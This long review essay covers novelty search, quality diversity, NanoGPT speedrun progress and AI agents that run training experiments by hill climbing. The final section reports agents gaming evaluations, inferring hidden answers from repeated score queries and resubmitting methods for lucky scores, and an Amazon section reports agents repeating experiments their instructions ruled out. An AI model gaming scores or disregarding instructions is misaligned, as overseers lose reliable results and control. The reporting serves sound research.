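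Mouret and Clune found that MAP-Elites often produced a better solution than methods that searched only for the best one, though they called their data preliminary. *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?* (Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret, 2019) reports that quality diversity was also far better than goal-directed search at matching Picbreeder images. The quality diversity searches still had a target image, so the 2011 searches seem to have failed partly because they discarded too much, not only because they had a goal.

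It is less clear how much the variety contributes to these methods' success. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?* (2023) points out that most studies compare them with a search for a single objective, which is a weak baseline on deceptive problems. Few compare them with methods that pursue several objectives at once.

### Does novelty search need a walled maze?

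Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze to test novelty search in an unbounded space. Robots could then keep reaching new places for ever by wandering around outside. Novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and goal-directed search in 2. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) describes the same weakness more generally. In a large space of behaviours, novelty search can spend most of its effort in unproductive areas.

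Lehman and Stanley reply that the goal-directed search did no better, so the failure of novelty search is no reason to go back to goals. That's true of this maze, but the result is no reason to prefer novelty either. Science is probably more like the open maze than the closed one, because the number of untried experiments is endless and most would teach us very little.

The behaviour description also contains some knowledge of the goal. The robot had to reach a certain place, and the description recorded where it stopped. Lehman and Stanley tried other descriptions to see how much this mattered:

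- When they recorded 200 positions along the robot's route, novelty search still solved the hard maze consistently.
- When they recorded only which square of a 4-by-4 grid the robot stopped in, the search took about three times as long.
- When they recorded only the robot's distance from the exit, it succeeded in 11 of 40 runs.

So the description can be very detailed or fairly crude, but it has to keep useful stepping stones distinct. The third description treats robots in opposite corners as identical if they are equally far from the exit. The successful descriptions all record positions, a natural choice for a designer who knows that the task is to cross a maze. But scientists often don't know which differences matter, and much of Du Fay's work on electricity was finding out.

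*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains that the maze is a metaphor for search in general. Lehman and Stanley also found that novelty search worked outside mazes, evolving two-legged robots that walked further than robots selected for how far they walked. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* extends the argument to technology, mathematics and art, which have no single fixed goal.

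I think a field can lack a shared goal even though everyone in it has one.

Pursuing a goal sometimes works in science. Einstein set out to explain gravity and succeeded, though not by a direct route. Novelty search also relies on many trials, which are easy to run in a simulation. It needed about 35,000 to solve the hard maze, far more than most laboratories could run. Lehman and Stanley themselves say that novelty search is "not a panacea".

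### Evidence from language models

Language models now do much of this kind of searching. The model proposes a change to a program, a computer scores the result, and a set of rules determines which program to change next. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, combines MAP-Elites with "islands", separate populations like those in Wright's theory. Of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it improved the best known results on about a fifth, according to *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026).

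This success doesn't show that the variety helped. To test the features separately, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, started with a simple hill climber that always changes the best program found so far. They added features one at a time until they had OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, and built up a second system in the same way. In all, they compared 30 sets of rules on three mathematical problems with four language models, using more than 3.1 million model responses.

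No set of rules was reliably best. Occasionally returning to a random earlier program helped with some combinations of model and problem and hurt with others. Adding MAP-Elites and islands gave no consistent gain, and the full OpenEvolve versions generally did worse than simpler ones.

This is the strongest recent evidence against a general rule that more variety is better. It is weaker evidence against Lehman and Stanley's claim about deceptive problems, because the problems tested may not have been very deceptive. Gupta and colleagues found that runs with good early scores tended to finish well, whereas in a deceptive problem early scores would predict final scores poorly.

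Many earlier comparisons used too few runs to be conclusive. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three search strategies 40 times each on several tasks. In one task, the strategy that ranked last when judged by a single run ranked first when judged by the best of 40. The maze result is more reliable because it is based on 40 runs per method and the difference was very large.

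Researchers can also let the model choose how to search. In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' AgentDiscover, an AI agent can look up the best program for each idea, as MAP-Elites would, or use any other rule. From time to time, a new agent takes over with access to the records but not to its predecessor's reasoning, which resembles a random restart that keeps the archive. On eleven standard tasks, the system matched or beat every rival that used the same model.

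These tasks all have a score. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) examines what models do without one. It recreates Picbreeder with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can interpret pictures, in place of the users. It measures variety by how much the captions of the published pictures differ in meaning.

| Who chose the pictures | Spread of captions |
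|---|---|
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.692 |
| The model | 0.696 |
| The model, with a quarter of selections made at random | 0.717 |
| The model, with 1,000 different personalities | 0.734 |
| People | 0.730 |

On its own, the model published dozens of slight variations on the same few shapes. It also took smaller steps than people did. One human lineage went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while the model reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

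Giving the model 1,000 personalities raised the spread of captions to the human level. But 10% to 20% of the pictures in those collections were noisy patterns that people could not interpret, and these contributed to the high score. A measure of novelty can therefore also be misleading if it counts differences that nobody cares about.

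## How training methods for AI have improved

Progress is easier to measure in training language models than in breeding pictures, because researchers can compare how much computing each method needs to reach a given level of performance. In a public contest to train one small model faster, progress came from dozens of mostly modest gains. For large models, two changes seem to account for most of the progress between 2012 and 2023, but neither departed especially far from existing methods.

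### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024, contributors train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips and try to reach a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text as fast as possible (Jordan, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*). Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). A loss of 3.28 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^(−3.28), or about 3.8%. The model has about 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Contributors may change almost anything except the text, and must run their code enough times to rule out luck.

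Training initially took 45 minutes, in May 2024. By April 2026, the list had 82 records and training took a little over 80 seconds, which is about 33 times faster, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. The table shows some of the early records.

| Record | Main change | Minutes before | Minutes after | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Better learning rate, new way to mark word positions | 45 | 31.4 | 43% |
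| 3 | Muon, a new optimiser | 31.4 | 24.9 | 26% |
| 5 | Four changes to the network and its starting values | 22.3 | 15.2 | 47% |
| 7 | Newer version of the PyTorch software | 13.1 | 12.0 | 9% |
| 12 | FlexAttention, a new software tool | 7.2 | 5.03 | 43% |
| 18 | One constant lowered from 30 to 15 | 3.57 | 3.4 | 5% |
| 21 | Smaller batches of text | 2.992 | 2.933 | 2% |

Gains like these multiply, because each one speeds up code that earlier gains have already made faster. The 20 improvements up to record 21 made training 45/2.933 = 15.3 times as fast, an average gain of 15.3^(1/20) − 1, or about 15%. Adding the gains instead would give 308%, or training about four times as fast. The four largest gains together made training 4.0 times as fast and the other sixteen 3.9 times, so the large and small gains contributed about equally.

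Later gains were smaller. The 63 records after record 19 cut the time by another 57%, and none contributed more than 8%. The average cut was about 1.3% per record, since 0.987^63 is about 0.44.

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record time stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by a fifth in three months. The pause did not mean that the contest had reached a local peak.

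On a random landscape, each improvement should take longer to find than the last. METR was surprised to find no sign of this in the later records, where a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work throughout. Two leading contributors said that good ideas were getting scarcer but that they had become better at finding them. They spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The 16-hour figure is rough because it rests on those two interviews and an AI model's guesses about how long each change took.

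### Small edits that carry a lot of earlier work

Large speedups did not always need deep ideas. In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) rated the first 77 records for originality. Shallow and moderate ideas made training about 21 times faster, out of a total speedup of 31 times. Muon, which METR rated a breakthrough, gave a smaller speedup than FlexAttention, which contributors mostly just had to switch to.

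But other people had worked hard on FlexAttention before the speedrun used it. METR credits imported ideas with a factor of 6.7, adapted ones with 3.0 and ideas invented for the speedrun with only 1.6. Much of the early progress therefore resembles a simulated scientist copying a colleague's whole solution, since a small edit to the code may bring in the result of a search that somebody else has already done. About a third of the records after the first 20 used ideas invented for the contest.

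Muon also built on earlier work. An optimiser is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of text, and Muon evens out each adjustment so that a few directions don't dominate it. Jordan traces the calculation to a draft by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who had proposed it for an older optimiser called Shampoo. The obvious exact method would have been too slow, so Jordan's group found a fast approximation by trial and error, partly in an earlier contest to train image classifiers. Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2.

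Some of the other methods may work only on small models, as Jordan expects of the constant in record 18. Contributors used the code from October 2024 to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which matched an older model of that size at 40% of the cost. This 2.5-fold saving was smaller than the gain of at least 3.4-fold on the small model by then, although the two tests measured performance differently.

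### Removing one innovation at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines a longer period and much larger models. An earlier study had estimated that better methods reduced the computing needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The paper investigates which methods were responsible.

Researchers started with a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more computing the network needed to reach the same loss. For most components, it needed less than twice as much.

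The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results, including the switch to transformers from an older type of network, predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain from all the changes together was 7.9-fold. This is a mild form of epistasis, in which each change helps less when the others are present. The speedrun's total doesn't have this problem, because contributors timed each record with the earlier changes already in place.

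A factor of 7.9 is far below 22,000. Rough allowances for better data and other changes that Gundlach and colleagues did not test raise it only to about 76. They therefore asked whether some changes help more when the computing budget is larger.

They compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading type before 2017, at several sizes. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer. To reach a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends to a typical large model of 2023 gives the following breakdown:

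| Change | Reduction in computing | Share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The factors multiply, so each one's share of the progress is calculated using logarithms. The total reduction is a factor of 3,360, and the share for transformers is ln 352 / ln 3,360, or 72%. Two changes together account for 88% of the progress.

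This breakdown depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, fewer than the speedrun's model, and the LSTMs might have done better with more tuning. The two changes still accounted for most of the progress when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two trends by 25% either way. However, the earlier estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times their total. They left out most improvements in training data, which could explain part of the gap.

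*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a 2013 survey by Katja Grace, which found that improvements in areas such as chess programs and physics simulations tended to be incremental and fairly smooth. But the estimated advantage of transformers grew from 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets to 352-fold at 2023 budgets. If these estimates are right, one invention can produce years of steady progress while budgets grow, so a smooth record doesn't show that there were many small inventions. It also means that better methods may bring little benefit without more computing, which matters for forecasts, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains.

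### Why a small test can miss a large gain

Researchers usually test ideas on small models because large ones are expensive. Suppose that one change always makes training 1.3 times as efficient, while another makes it only 0.8 times as efficient in a small test but doubles its advantage whenever the budget grows tenfold. (These numbers are invented.)

| Budget compared with the test | First change | Second change |
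|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 6.4 |

A hill climber that tests only small models would keep the first change and reject the second, even though the second is far better for a large model. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that useful methods like the second may remain undiscovered.

Small tests misled researchers about how to balance model size against the amount of training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most extra computing on a larger model and relatively little on more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow in equal proportion. The two rules are about equally efficient at the model sizes Kaplan's team tested, but their efficiency differs at larger sizes. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the 2020 models.

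Correcting this mistake required almost no change to the training code, since developers only had to choose a smaller model and more text. This very small change produced a large gain, but testing whether it was worth making was difficult.

Another obstacle is the number of neighbours to test. In *Local Search is State of the Art for NAS Benchmarks*, White, Nolen and Savani (2020) used hill climbing to design networks that classify images. It beat more complicated methods on collections of about 15,000 and 423,000 designs. But in a space of 10^18 designs, it did worse than choosing at random. Each design there had 136 neighbours, and in one trial the search used up its budget of 100 tests before it had tested all the neighbours of its starting point, so it did not fail by getting stuck on a peak.

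### Was the transformer a leap?

The transformer has the largest estimated gain, so it is the best test of whether a large gain needs a large step. Its main ancestors are well documented:

- **1997:** Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward.
- **2014:** Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le used one LSTM to compress a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and another to write a translation from it.
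- **2014:** Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the second network look back at every word of the original and decide how much weight to give each. This is called attention, and it helped most with long sentences.
- **2016:** Ankur Parikh and colleagues used attention without an LSTM to judge whether one sentence follows from another.
- **May 2017:** Jonas Gehring and colleagues replaced the LSTMs in a translation system with convolutions, which can process all the words of a training sentence at once. They kept attention and added numbers that mark each word's position.

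In June 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues presented the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. They removed both LSTMs and convolutions and let the words of a sentence attend to each other in every layer. For each word, the network calculates a query q, a key k and a value v, which are all lists of numbers. The weight that word i gives to word j is proportional to

e^(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d),

where d is the length of the lists. The output for word i is the average of all the values, using these weights.

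The transformer kept the two-part layout, attention and position numbers of earlier translation systems. It also used two methods for making deep networks easier to train, which other researchers had published in 2015 and 2016. The transformer was a fairly small step by the standard applied to Du Fay's discovery, under which a step is small if most of the earlier methods survive. The earlier systems were also useful in their own right, so researchers had reasons to build them without knowing where they would lead. Weston and Foerster (2025) similarly say in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that AI's major advances took many smaller results and dead ends.

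However, a search that changed one part at a time might have missed the transformer. Attention alone takes no account of word order, so removing the LSTM from a translation system without adding position numbers would have made it much worse. Gehring's team had already shown that position numbers worked. A list of the ideas that led to the transformer also makes the path look easier than it was, because it leaves out the many others that looked just as promising in 2016.

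In its first results, the transformer scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, about two points more than the best earlier system. This was a clear improvement, but the much larger advantage that came later was hard to predict from it.

### The hardware lottery

The transformer also suited the available chips. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do many calculations at once, and a transformer can process all the words of a training text together, while an LSTM has to process them one at a time. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that ideas often win because they suit existing hardware and software, not because they are better.

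Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had many of the key methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them slowly. Neural networks became popular in the 2010s, when researchers began to train them on GPUs, which companies had developed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues trained one of similar size on three machines with GPUs.

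Popular methods can become locked in because chipmakers design new chips for them. Other methods then run slowly and attract fewer researchers to improve them. RWKV-7, an alternative to the transformer that carries a memory forward as an LSTM does, may be an example. BlinkDL reports in *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* that RWKV-7 reached the speedrun's target loss in 3,200 training steps, while the transformer that held the record in November 2024 took 3,242. But the notes on an earlier version describe the code as inefficient and include a request for help from GPU programmers. The speedrun measures time, so slow code can stop a method from winning even if it learns more from each step.

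One objection is that chips can't directly explain the transformer's advantage in Gundlach and colleagues' results, because the researchers counted calculations, not time. Chips may still have had an indirect effect by drawing research towards transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale up LSTMs, whereas many people have spent years tuning transformers.

It is also reasonable to prefer a method that runs well on cheap chips. That preference is a mistake only if a different combination of chips and methods would have worked better, and nobody can rerun history to find out. Critics who think science is stuck on a local peak face the same difficulty.

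Neural networks also show that lock-in need not last. They were at a disadvantage for decades, until the video game market funded chips that happened to suit them. Researchers had not planned this, but the chips let the field move away from its established methods, much as a change in the weather can let a population leave a fitness peak. The shift also required people who were still working on neural networks.

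### Can AI agents repeat the speedrun?

The speedrun's records also make a good test for AI research agents, AI systems that propose, code and run experiments with little human help. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave agents the code from one record and asked them to match the next. They did this for 19 pairs of records and scored each attempt by the share of the improvement it recovered:

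(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record).

Record 13, for example, cut the time from 5.03 minutes to 4.66. An agent that reached 4.92 minutes would have recovered 0.11/0.37, or 30%.

Some agents received no hints. Others received an outline of the new code, a description in words, a short paper or a combination of these. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the improvement on average. Hints helped, but the agents still struggled to reproduce many of the changes, even when they knew what to change. They also gained little from hill climbing. Twenty separate attempts from the starting code generally did at least as well as attempts that built on the best version so far.

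Those models are well over a year old. In METR's 2026 tests, six agents started from record 78 without hints, and each could spend up to $10,000. The apparent gains of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR timed their code again. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, roughly as much as one or two human records. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of these two agents' ideas, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs".

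Newer models did much better in August 2026, in a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 models, all without internet access. The runs started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600.

| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
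|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 20% from 2025, because the agents had days to work and only needed to improve the optimiser and its settings. None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method. Their successful changes resembled published ones, which may have been in some models' training data.

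The best agents did more than keep each change that helped. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, removed two of its earlier improvements after a later change had made them useless. When Fable 5 could find no more single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together. A strict hill climber can get stuck when progress requires such a pair, because it rejects each change on its own. Fable 5 avoided this by making both changes at once.

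## AI agents that keep each change that works

The best speedrun agents sometimes removed old changes or tested two new ones together. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, gave an agent a stricter rule: make a change, test it, and keep it only if the result improves. This is hill climbing with a language model proposing the steps. It works well when tests are quick and measure what people want. At Amazon, where a test could take most of a day, agents got stuck until a person or another agent redirected them. Agents also exploit loopholes in the score.

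### Five minutes per experiment

As Karpathy (2026) explains in *autoresearch*, the program has three main files. The first prepares the data and calculates the score, and it never changes. The second contains instructions in plain English, which a person writes. The third is the training code, a simplified version of Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a kit for training small language models cheaply. The agent may change anything in this third file, and it repeats four steps:

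1. Edit the training code.
2. Train a small model for five minutes on one GPU.
3. Measure the model's loss on text it has not seen.
4. Keep the edit if the loss fell, and otherwise restore the previous version.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

Karpathy left a private version running for two days. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, so about 97% of the experiments didn't help. Some of the 20 corrected oversights, such as a missing scaling factor in the attention calculation (The Bitcoin Street Journal, 2026, *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch*).

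The agent had worked on a 12-layer model. Karpathy then made the same changes to a 24-layer model and timed how long eight H100 chips took to train it to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records a fall from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. If the 20 changes contributed equally, each made training about 0.6% faster. A second round cut the time to 1.65 hours, according to the software company Apidog.

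The success on a larger model is important evidence that the changes work. Among 700 experiments, some changes will look helpful by luck, but a lucky result on a small model would not make a larger one train faster. Results also vary between runs, so Karpathy averaged five runs of the new code. When he ran the previous record's code seven times, three of the models fell short of GPT-2.

That previous record had cut the time much more, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, mainly by switching to a different collection of training text. Karpathy had tried several other collections without success before another contributor found this one. The agent in the published version of autoresearch could not have made this change, because it may not edit the file that sets the training data.

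### What counts as a neighbour

When an AI agent modifies training code, the neighbours of the current version are, in effect, the edits that the agent's model is likely to write, given that code, its instructions and the information it has about earlier experiments. An edit can change one number or rewrite the whole network. On a map of protein variants, by contrast, a neighbour is one mutation away, whoever is searching.

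Ellis and Castro (2026), in *Don't gamble, GAMBLe*, use the term "effective landscape" for a landscape that depends on the model doing the search. A program gets the same score whichever model wrote it, but one model may be stuck at a program that another can easily improve. In their experiments, models wrote programs to pack irregular shapes into a small rectangle. Under a simple greedy search, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B had a median score of 45.0, while Claude Opus 4.6, which does better on most coding tests, had 21.5. More elaborate search methods did not help consistently; one raised Opus's median by 46 points, and another lowered it by 5.

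The neighbourhood also depends on the agent's memory. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* by Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), agents improved the training code for three small models. They made 1,197 attempts and kept 45 changes, a success rate close to Karpathy's. In a separate comparison on one of the tasks, 200 attempts produced 16 improvements when agents could read the records of earlier attempts, but only 3 when they could not. In bacteria, by contrast, a failed mutation does not make the next one better.

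Some critics said that Karpathy had only rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that AI companies have used for years to tune models automatically. Karpathy replied that the older methods were much weaker, because a language model can write any code and learn from previous experiments. This does widen the range of possible steps, but agents may not use much of it. Ning and colleagues classed 157 of the 1,197 attempts, or 13%, as changes to the network's architecture. Other attempts also rewrote parts of the program, so 13% is a minimum for structural changes, but the agents still mostly combined known techniques.

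### Better optimisers make smaller edits

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* that the best models find improvements close to existing solutions, although a language model can propose a very large change. They tested 15 models on 8 tasks, including planning a salesman's route, finding equations to fit data and writing rules for packing boxes. In each run, a model produced 30 generations of 10 candidates, and the program chose parents from the best fifth of the population.

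The models that did best were local refiners, which made frequent small improvements and produced candidates that became more alike as the search went on. Weaker models moved between very different solutions, made an occasional large gain and then stalled. On a route with 60 cities, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Mistral 7B did about equally well in one attempt. But Gemini kept improving its routes, while Mistral kept producing new ones that were no better.

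Larger edits were associated with worse final results, but the association disappeared when Zhang and colleagues controlled for how often a model's candidates beat their parents. Large edits therefore seem to hurt results mainly because they are less likely to be improvements. Kauffman and Levin had found something similar with long jumps. Novelty helped only when the search stayed close to good solutions.

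Part of this result is almost true by definition, since a run with more improvements will tend to finish higher. A further experiment by Zhang and colleagues is more convincing. They replaced some of a good refiner's candidates with candidates from a weaker refiner that was about as good at solving the task in one attempt. The more they replaced, the worse the results became on the route and packing tasks, though the effect was less consistent on the prompt-improvement task. But the two models may also have differed in other ways. All 15 models are now old, and newer ones may make large edits more reliably.

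### Twelve weeks at Amazon

An experiment on a commercial system can take hours, and the system may have several goals. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* that they used Karpathy's method for twelve weeks to improve two parts of Amazon's book recommendations, running more than 220 experiments.

The first system, the matching system, places similar books close together in a mathematical space. Its score, recall, is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books closest to one they have already bought. Each experiment took 9 to 19 hours, so the agents ran only about 60. The second, the grouping system, sorts books into groups and subgroups, and its score measures how similar the books in each group are. Its experiments took 6 to 52 minutes each and cost about 760 times less, and the agents ran more than 150 of them.

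Recall rose from 3.79%, which engineers had reached after four weeks of tuning by hand, to 6.90%. That 1.82-fold increase was on the best of 11 test dates, and the average increase was 1.63-fold. The grouping score rose 2.1-fold, from 0.348 to 0.735. Both scores come from past data, and the paper does not show whether customers get better recommendations.

Chandran and colleagues describe five ways in which the agents failed:

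| Failure | Example | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Technical faults | A bug left all but one GPU idle for over ten hours | 18% of matching experiments; 37% in the worst grouping run |
| Forgetting | Agents repeated experiments that had already failed | About 5 times in matching; at least 6 in grouping |
| Stagnation | Agents kept making tiny changes after progress had stopped | 5 or more experiments in each system |
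| Ignoring cost | Agents stuck with an idea that hardly helped | 10 grouping experiments in a row |
| Fixation on the score | Agents improved the main score but made the groups less useful | No grouping run met all three goals |

Agents in the grouping system had instructions not to retest training for 100 passes through the data, which had already failed. They still retested it at least six times, usually arguing that circumstances had changed. These retests only wasted time, although a change that failed earlier can sometimes help once the rest of the code is different.

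### How the search got moving again

We would expect a hill climber on a local peak to stagnate. In one grouping run, five experiments in a row changed the score by no more than 0.008. The agents kept adjusting the same design and did not detect that it had little room for improvement.

The history of the matching system shows that a search can escape a local optimum by allowing larger steps or by adding agents with different jobs.

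| Who searched | Best recall | Compared with hand tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, by hand | 3.79% | 1.00 |
| One agent that could change settings and network design | 3.73% | 0.98 |
| One agent that could rewrite all the training code | 4.17% | 1.10 |
| The same, with an agent that repaired faulty code | 5.48% | 1.45 |
| The same, with a critic | 6.90% | 1.82 |

The critic is an agent that steps in only when recall has risen by less than 8% over five experiments. It reads the record and writes a few sentences suggesting a different direction. The researcher agent turns this advice into code, and the advice no longer applies after the next success. Chandran and colleagues chose five experiments by trial and error. With three, the critic reacted to noise, and with eight, the agents wasted a lot of computing before it stepped in.

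The critic gave its most useful advice when the researcher agent kept trying new ways to combine compressed data about each book. It wrote that "the gap is not a modeling problem" and told the researcher to describe which books customers buy together. Recall rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three experiments, and later work on the same idea raised it to 6.90%. The critic used the record of failures to choose where to search next, whereas a random restart would have left the local peak without using that record.

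The table does not prove that the critic caused the whole final gain, because each stage also built on earlier ones and came after more experiments. The critic, Claude Opus 4.6, was also a stronger model than the researcher, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a stronger researcher might have needed less advice.

In the grouping system, people redirected the agent between runs. Chandran and colleagues conclude that agents work well within one approach but need outside help to change to another. However, the agent's first climb, without such help, raised the score from 0.348 to 0.691, 89% of the total gain. People then tried using only the books' content, a change that a strict hill climber would have rejected because the score fell to 0.633. Combining content with customers' behaviour then raised the score to 0.735.

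Hill climbing can also keep changes that no longer help, like the two that Kimi K3 removed in the speedrun. Prime Intellect looked for more of these by removing the components of finished programs one at a time. In the most thorough round, where the model could also retune some settings, this saved about 20 training steps.

### Agents against 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from August 2026, compared hill-climbing agents with human experts. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested each in about 30 minutes on one GPU and shared their results.

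Three to five tests measured each behaviour. The score for a test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. Shares of 80%, 50% and 20% give (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2)^(1/3), or 43%. If one share is zero, the overall score is zero, so a method has to improve the results on every test. The method also must not make the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

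The 28 human researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven behaviours. The Anthropic team turned each idea into code and tested it with three random seeds. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results.

The agents beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours, taking from almost no time to 14.5 hours, with an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's other abilities. For the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

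The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents tested about 150 methods per behaviour and learned from each result, while the humans had one attempt per idea. Picking the best of many noisy results also exaggerates how good that method is. If 150 methods were equally good, the top one would still score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The study therefore shows that many quick experiments can beat one carefully considered idea, but not that the agents think of better ideas. Their first attempts were generally worse than the best human one, since they usually needed hours to catch up.

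Human ideas didn't help as starting points either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and both groups did about equally well. Left to themselves, the agents explored narrowly. When they worked on the tendency to agree with users' mistakes, 98% of their methods were versions of one published approach. But agents that explored more widely did not score better.

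An earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, found that variety did matter. It ran nine agents at once. They improved faster and finished higher when each started with a different research direction than when all nine were free to choose, because the agents that chose freely soon settled on a few methods. The later study used a newer model and gave its agents a shared survey of the literature, but it did not test whether either change explains the different result.

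### What the score needs to be like

Karpathy thinks the loop will work for any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate". Speed matters because most experiments fail. At Karpathy's success rate of one in 35, an agent finds an improvement about every three hours if experiments take five minutes, but only about every three weeks if they take 15 hours. Software tests are often quick. The software developer Willison reports that Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a version of autoresearch to make Liquid, the company's tool for producing web pages, 53% faster at its main work.

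The score also has to distinguish between failures. In one of Ellis and Castro's puzzles, models had to write a program that finds a path through a grid. The path had to visit every free square, and its list of moves had to read the same backwards. A path that broke either rule scored zero, even if it reached 90% of the squares. Models wrote more than 120,000 programs, all of which scored zero. Many contained sensible reasoning, but without partial credit, no search method could identify the ones closest to working and build on them.

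A good score must also predict success elsewhere. Chen and colleagues checked the agents' best methods on a test the agents never saw, and all ten beat the original model. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised only one test, the improvement did not carry over. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system, and the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

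### When agents game the score

A hill climber keeps any change that raises the score, including tricks that improve nothing else. Wen and colleagues found a clear example in agents that had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, some of which were wrong. The agents never saw the correct answers to the test questions, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score each time.

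Some agents used the scores to work out the answers. They found the five questions they were least sure about, changed the answer to one of them and submitted everything again. Each question had only two possible answers, so the change in the score showed which one was right. They could then submit the correct answer without having improved the training method.

Limiting submissions stopped this only when the agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, they just used their submissions more carefully. None of the researchers had predicted this trick or several others, and when they tried to block these tricks, the agents found new ones.

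The later study had stronger safeguards. A second AI model read the agents' code before each experiment, and another reviewed their work afterwards. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a final result, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection, and agents that tried harder could be more difficult to catch.

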